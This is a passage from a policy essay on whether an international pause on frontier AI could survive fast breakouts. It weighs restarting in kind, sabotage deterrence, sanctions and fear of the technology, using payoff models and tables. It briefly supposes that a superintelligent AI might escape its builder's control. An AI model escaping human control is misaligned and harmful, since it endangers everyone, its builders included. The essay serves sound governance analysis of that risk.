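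| Registering clusters above 16 H100s | Lengthens training on hidden chips | That no cluster is missing | Little effect on an open breakout |
| Limiting research | Stops training time from shrinking as methods improve | What researchers are working on | Small secret projects; surveillance of scientists |
| Notice of withdrawal | Adds a wait before the breakout | That restricted work has not resumed | A cheat can ignore it |
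| Removing chips from a departing state | Adds time to regain chips | That the chips have left or no longer work | The state may refuse, or never sign |
| Licences from several governments | Adds time to regain working chips | That nobody has bypassed the locks | Governments can use them for coercion |
| Data centers in third countries | Adds time to regain chips; speeds up the response | Where the chips are, and that others can disable them | Seizure by the host or a rival; reluctance to destroy them |

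## What would deter a state that could resume quickly?

If governments reject the stricter designs, keep their chips and models, and have breakout times of a few weeks, sanctions or negotiations would come too late to stop a breakout. An agreement could then last only if states expected to gain little by breaking out. They might expect little gain if their rivals could restart just as fast or sabotage their data centers, or if they feared the technology itself.

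### Restarting in kind

If every party has kept a shelved model and the chips to run it, a cheat's lead lasts only as long as its rivals take to notice and decide to respond, which was about three months in the earlier example. If inspectors could detect a restart within a day and governments had agreed in advance to restart in response, the lead would be a few days, and the cheat would have ended the pause for almost no gain.

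The value of a short lead depends on how fast AI is improving. RAND suggests that countries that don't reach advanced AI first could still pull ahead later if they cope better with the disruption it causes. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a rival might steal the leader's model, or keep nuclear weapons that the leader's AI can't disable. But at the rate of progress Forethought calculated for a hundredfold increase in compute, a three-month lead would be worth more than six years of ordinary progress. The threat of restarting in response is therefore a better deterrent early in a pause, before chips have piled up.

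When two states start level, each can more easily match the other's restart, but each is also more tempted to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race or pause. In the main case, a state level with a pausing rival can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing. A leader with a 90% chance can raise it only to 98%.

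The worst case is a race to restart, much like the rearmament race that Schelling feared. A government that wants to keep the pause may still restart because it suspects that its rival already has. Gan's illustrative values (2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 for a successful cheat and 0.6 for its victim) give an idea of how much suspicion an agreement could survive. Let q be the chance, in a government's view, that its rival has secretly restarted, and p the chance that either side would catch a secret restart in time. Waiting is the better choice when:

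(1 − q)(2.2p − 0.7) ≥ 0.4(1 − p)q

The left side is the expected loss from cheating on an honest rival, and the right side is the expected loss from waiting while the rival cheats.

| Chance of catching a secret restart in time | Suspicion at which a government restarts first |
|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
| 60% | 79% |
| 40% | 43% |
| 35% | 21% |

A government with good detection can wait even if it is fairly sure that its rival is cheating, but one with poor detection will restart if it thinks there is a one-in-five chance of cheating. A rumour during a crisis could easily raise suspicion to that level. Each government would also know how little it would take to alarm the other.

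A threat to restart in kind stabilises an agreement when the parties can restart equally fast, detect a restart quickly and survive being briefly behind. The threat must also be believable, but in Gan's model an honest country will not restart if it thinks a race would probably end in catastrophe.

### Sabotaging the violator

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a system of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to wreck the project before it was finished. The rivals would begin with covert sabotage and escalate if necessary to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and wider hostilities, and the state could back down at each step.

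To keep deterrence orderly, states would tell each other which projects they considered intolerable and build data centers far from cities. Hendrycks's main example of an intolerable project is a fleet of thousands of AI systems that do AI research without people.

The threat of attack is attractive for a pause with a short breakout time because a prepared cyberattack might take effect within hours, while sanctions need months. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this approach to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, because states would attack to prevent a breakthrough, not to retaliate for one. The bombing of Iran shows the limits of this approach, as the most dangerous uranium probably survived. Model weights would survive an attack even more easily, since a copy can be stored on a drive in another city.

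A state also has to know when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centers are poor guides to progress, because a better training method can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed far less computing infrastructure than competing American models. A government could miss a breakthrough like that, or mistake a new commercial cloud service for a military project and attack it. If each side expects the other to attack on weak evidence, each has a reason to strike first. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions whether rivals would recognise the critical threshold before someone crossed it.

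Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt their proposal. That is fair, but a verified pause would reduce the dangers. Inspectors would supply much of the missing information, and expelling them would be a far clearer warning than a gradual rise in capabilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise holds that mutual threats of sabotage are stable only if each side can see the other's projects well enough and can disrupt them.

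Rivals may not have time to act on a warning. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that a state could go from permitted uses of AI to a decisive advantage too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, automated research would take months to years to produce superintelligence. Nobody has observed the process, so neither side can settle the point. A state with a retained model could assemble its fleet of AI researchers within hours, and its rivals would then have only as long as the research took.

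Sabotage may also fail to do enough damage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state could rebuild its data centers or spread its training over many sites. MIRI adds that developers could restore the last good version of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of those it could have reached. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centers are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

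They are probably right about large training projects, which need sites that are slow to replace. They are less convincing about retained models, which can run at sites too small for satellites to spot reliably, so an attacker may not be able to find and bomb them.

The most serious doubt is whether a nuclear-armed state would dare to attack another. Wildeford and Delaney note that American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might be too frightened to carry out its threat. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and that would be dangerously unstable.

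In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over activity by the other that looks harmless. But they think either might risk nuclear war if its rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly, as the United States risked it over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A threat that becomes believable only at that point would do little to discourage the early stages of a breakout.

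Even a believable threat may not deter a state. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025). The objection is that a state loses its AI project whether it stops voluntarily or its rivals destroy it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that trying would be a heavy burden, because the state would have to protect its project and would face steadily worse attacks. An agreement answers the objection better, because a violator would lose the benefits of the pause as well as the project.

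In a later review of the debate, Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, put numbers on the argument:

- a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless
- a 60% chance that, if so, China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage
- a 60% chance that the United States would then back down

Together these give about 25%, which is one person's estimate for a world without an agreement. But that person takes the strategic logic seriously, and the estimate is too low for sabotage to be the main support of a pause. Delaney also thinks verification would be crucial to whether the arrangement could survive a secret breakout.

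Some researchers would rather make a breakout less frightening than threaten to punish it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it. Michael Mazarr, who worked on virtual nuclear arsenals in the 1990s, proposes combining mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. This could lower the risk of a preventive attack, although Delaney doubts that any earlier promise could bind a country that had become overwhelmingly strong.

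### Fear of the technology itself

A nuclear weapon endangers the state that builds it mainly through accidents and other states' reactions. A superintelligent AI might escape its builder's control, which would harm the state that won the race along with everyone else. Nuclear calculations counted finishing before others could respond as success for the violator, but with AI it might be a disaster. A government that takes this danger seriously has a reason to keep a pause even if nobody would catch it cheating.

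Roussel and colleagues use their model to ask when this fear is strong enough. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they chose after reviewing surveys of AI researchers. A pause in the model means slower development without that risk, and one of the two states still wins in the end. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs both states C. For a state that is level with a pausing rival, pausing is the better choice when:

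0.50 ≥ 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), so C ≥ 1.6

By this formula, a catastrophe has to be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. The table applies the full set of formulas to rivals of different strengths.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race if C is | Only the follower races if C is | Either both pause or both race if C is | Both pause if C is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
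| 50% (equal rivals) | Below 1.6 | – | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 80% | Below 2.9 | 2.9 to 3.1 | – | Above 3.1 |
| 90% | Below 1.0 | 1.0 to 3.7 | – | Above 3.7 |

For values between 1.6 and 8.9, two equal rivals will pause if they trust each other and race if they don't. A state that pauses alone gives up its best chance of winning and is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by its rival. Fear of AI therefore removes the need for inspectors only if it is very strong. A clear leader needs less persuading to pause because it would probably win anyway, while the follower needs more because pausing means almost certain defeat.

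Governments that expected a catastrophe to kill most of their citizens might well put C above nine, and then a pause could hold with little trust. But this depends on their accepting the 15% risk. If a government believed that its engineers had cut the risk to 1% without slowing their work, C would have to reach 38 before it preferred to pause, with the other inputs for equal rivals unchanged. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about the danger for later work, but a single government confident that the risk was low could undo an agreement that all the others had good reason to keep.

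Rendall and colleagues argue that concern about AI is growing, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the British AI safety summit of 2023 and the government institutes that followed it. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and the polls are largely American, so it is weak evidence of what leaders in Washington or Beijing would accept now. They also quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But they think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which leaves some room for restraint.

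A pause could weaken the fear that sustains it. Its main purpose is to give researchers time to make AI safer, and governments may decide too early that the researchers have succeeded. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success could breed complacency, as they believe decades without nuclear war have done. A state might then break out, sincerely believing that it was putting nobody at risk.

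As the fear fades, threats to restart at least become more believable. Fear and threats may both deter moderately well at some stage, but nobody knows how to tell when an agreement has reached it.

### Sanctions, trade and reputation

Sanctions are too slow to stop a fast breakout, but a state that expects them to last may decide that breaking out isn't worth it. On Gan's scale, inspectors had to catch 32% of breakouts in time to deter cheating. If sanctions and lost trade lowered the violator's payoff by 0.5 whether or not it succeeded, inspectors would have to catch only about 9%. This assumes that governments would keep the sanctions up, which Iklé doubted, and that a state with a large lead in AI would still need to trade with them.

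American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China give some idea of what such pressure can do. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* points out that within a year of tighter restrictions, the Chinese company SMIC was making Huawei phone chips that the rules were meant to prevent. The restrictions didn't stop China's AI programme, although China still has far less AI compute than the United States. They are a poor test of deterrence, because they did not punish China for breaking an agreement and Washington never promised to lift them in return for a pause.

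Concern for its reputation would also do little to restrain a government that thought a successful breakout would free it from needing anyone's trust.

### The fragility argument in premises

The Australian Institute of International Affairs article claims that a freeze on AI "fails the moment one suspects defection", because each party gives up an advantage today in the hope that its rivals are doing the same. In full, the argument that AI restraint is inherently fragile needs six premises:

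1. The agreement lets each state keep the means to resume restricted development quickly.
2. A state that resumes can get the forbidden result before the others can stop it.
3. The lead would be very valuable, and the others could not soon cancel it.
4. Any punishment afterwards would cost the state less than it had gained.
5. The state does not fear the technology enough to hold back for its own sake.
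6. Its rivals believe all this, and would rather race or attack than risk being left behind.

If all six premises are true, the agreement will collapse even if every state is complying. If any of premises 1 to 5 is false, the rivals must also know that it is false, or they may still act on premise 6.

| Mechanism | Premise it attacks | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting in kind | 3, by keeping the lead short | Detection is slow, a short lead is decisive, or a race is too dangerous to restart |
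| Sabotage that stops the project | 2 | The attacker can't find the chips, or fears retaliation |
| Wider attacks as punishment | 4 | The violator doubts that a rival would risk a war |
| Fear of losing control of AI | 5 | A state dismisses the danger or thinks it has solved it |
| Sanctions, lost trade and reputation | 4 | The violator no longer needs the others |
| Resilience against a rival's AI | 3 | The rival's lead is too large to withstand |
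| Inspections and reassurance | 6 | Rivals can't check the evidence or don't believe the promises |
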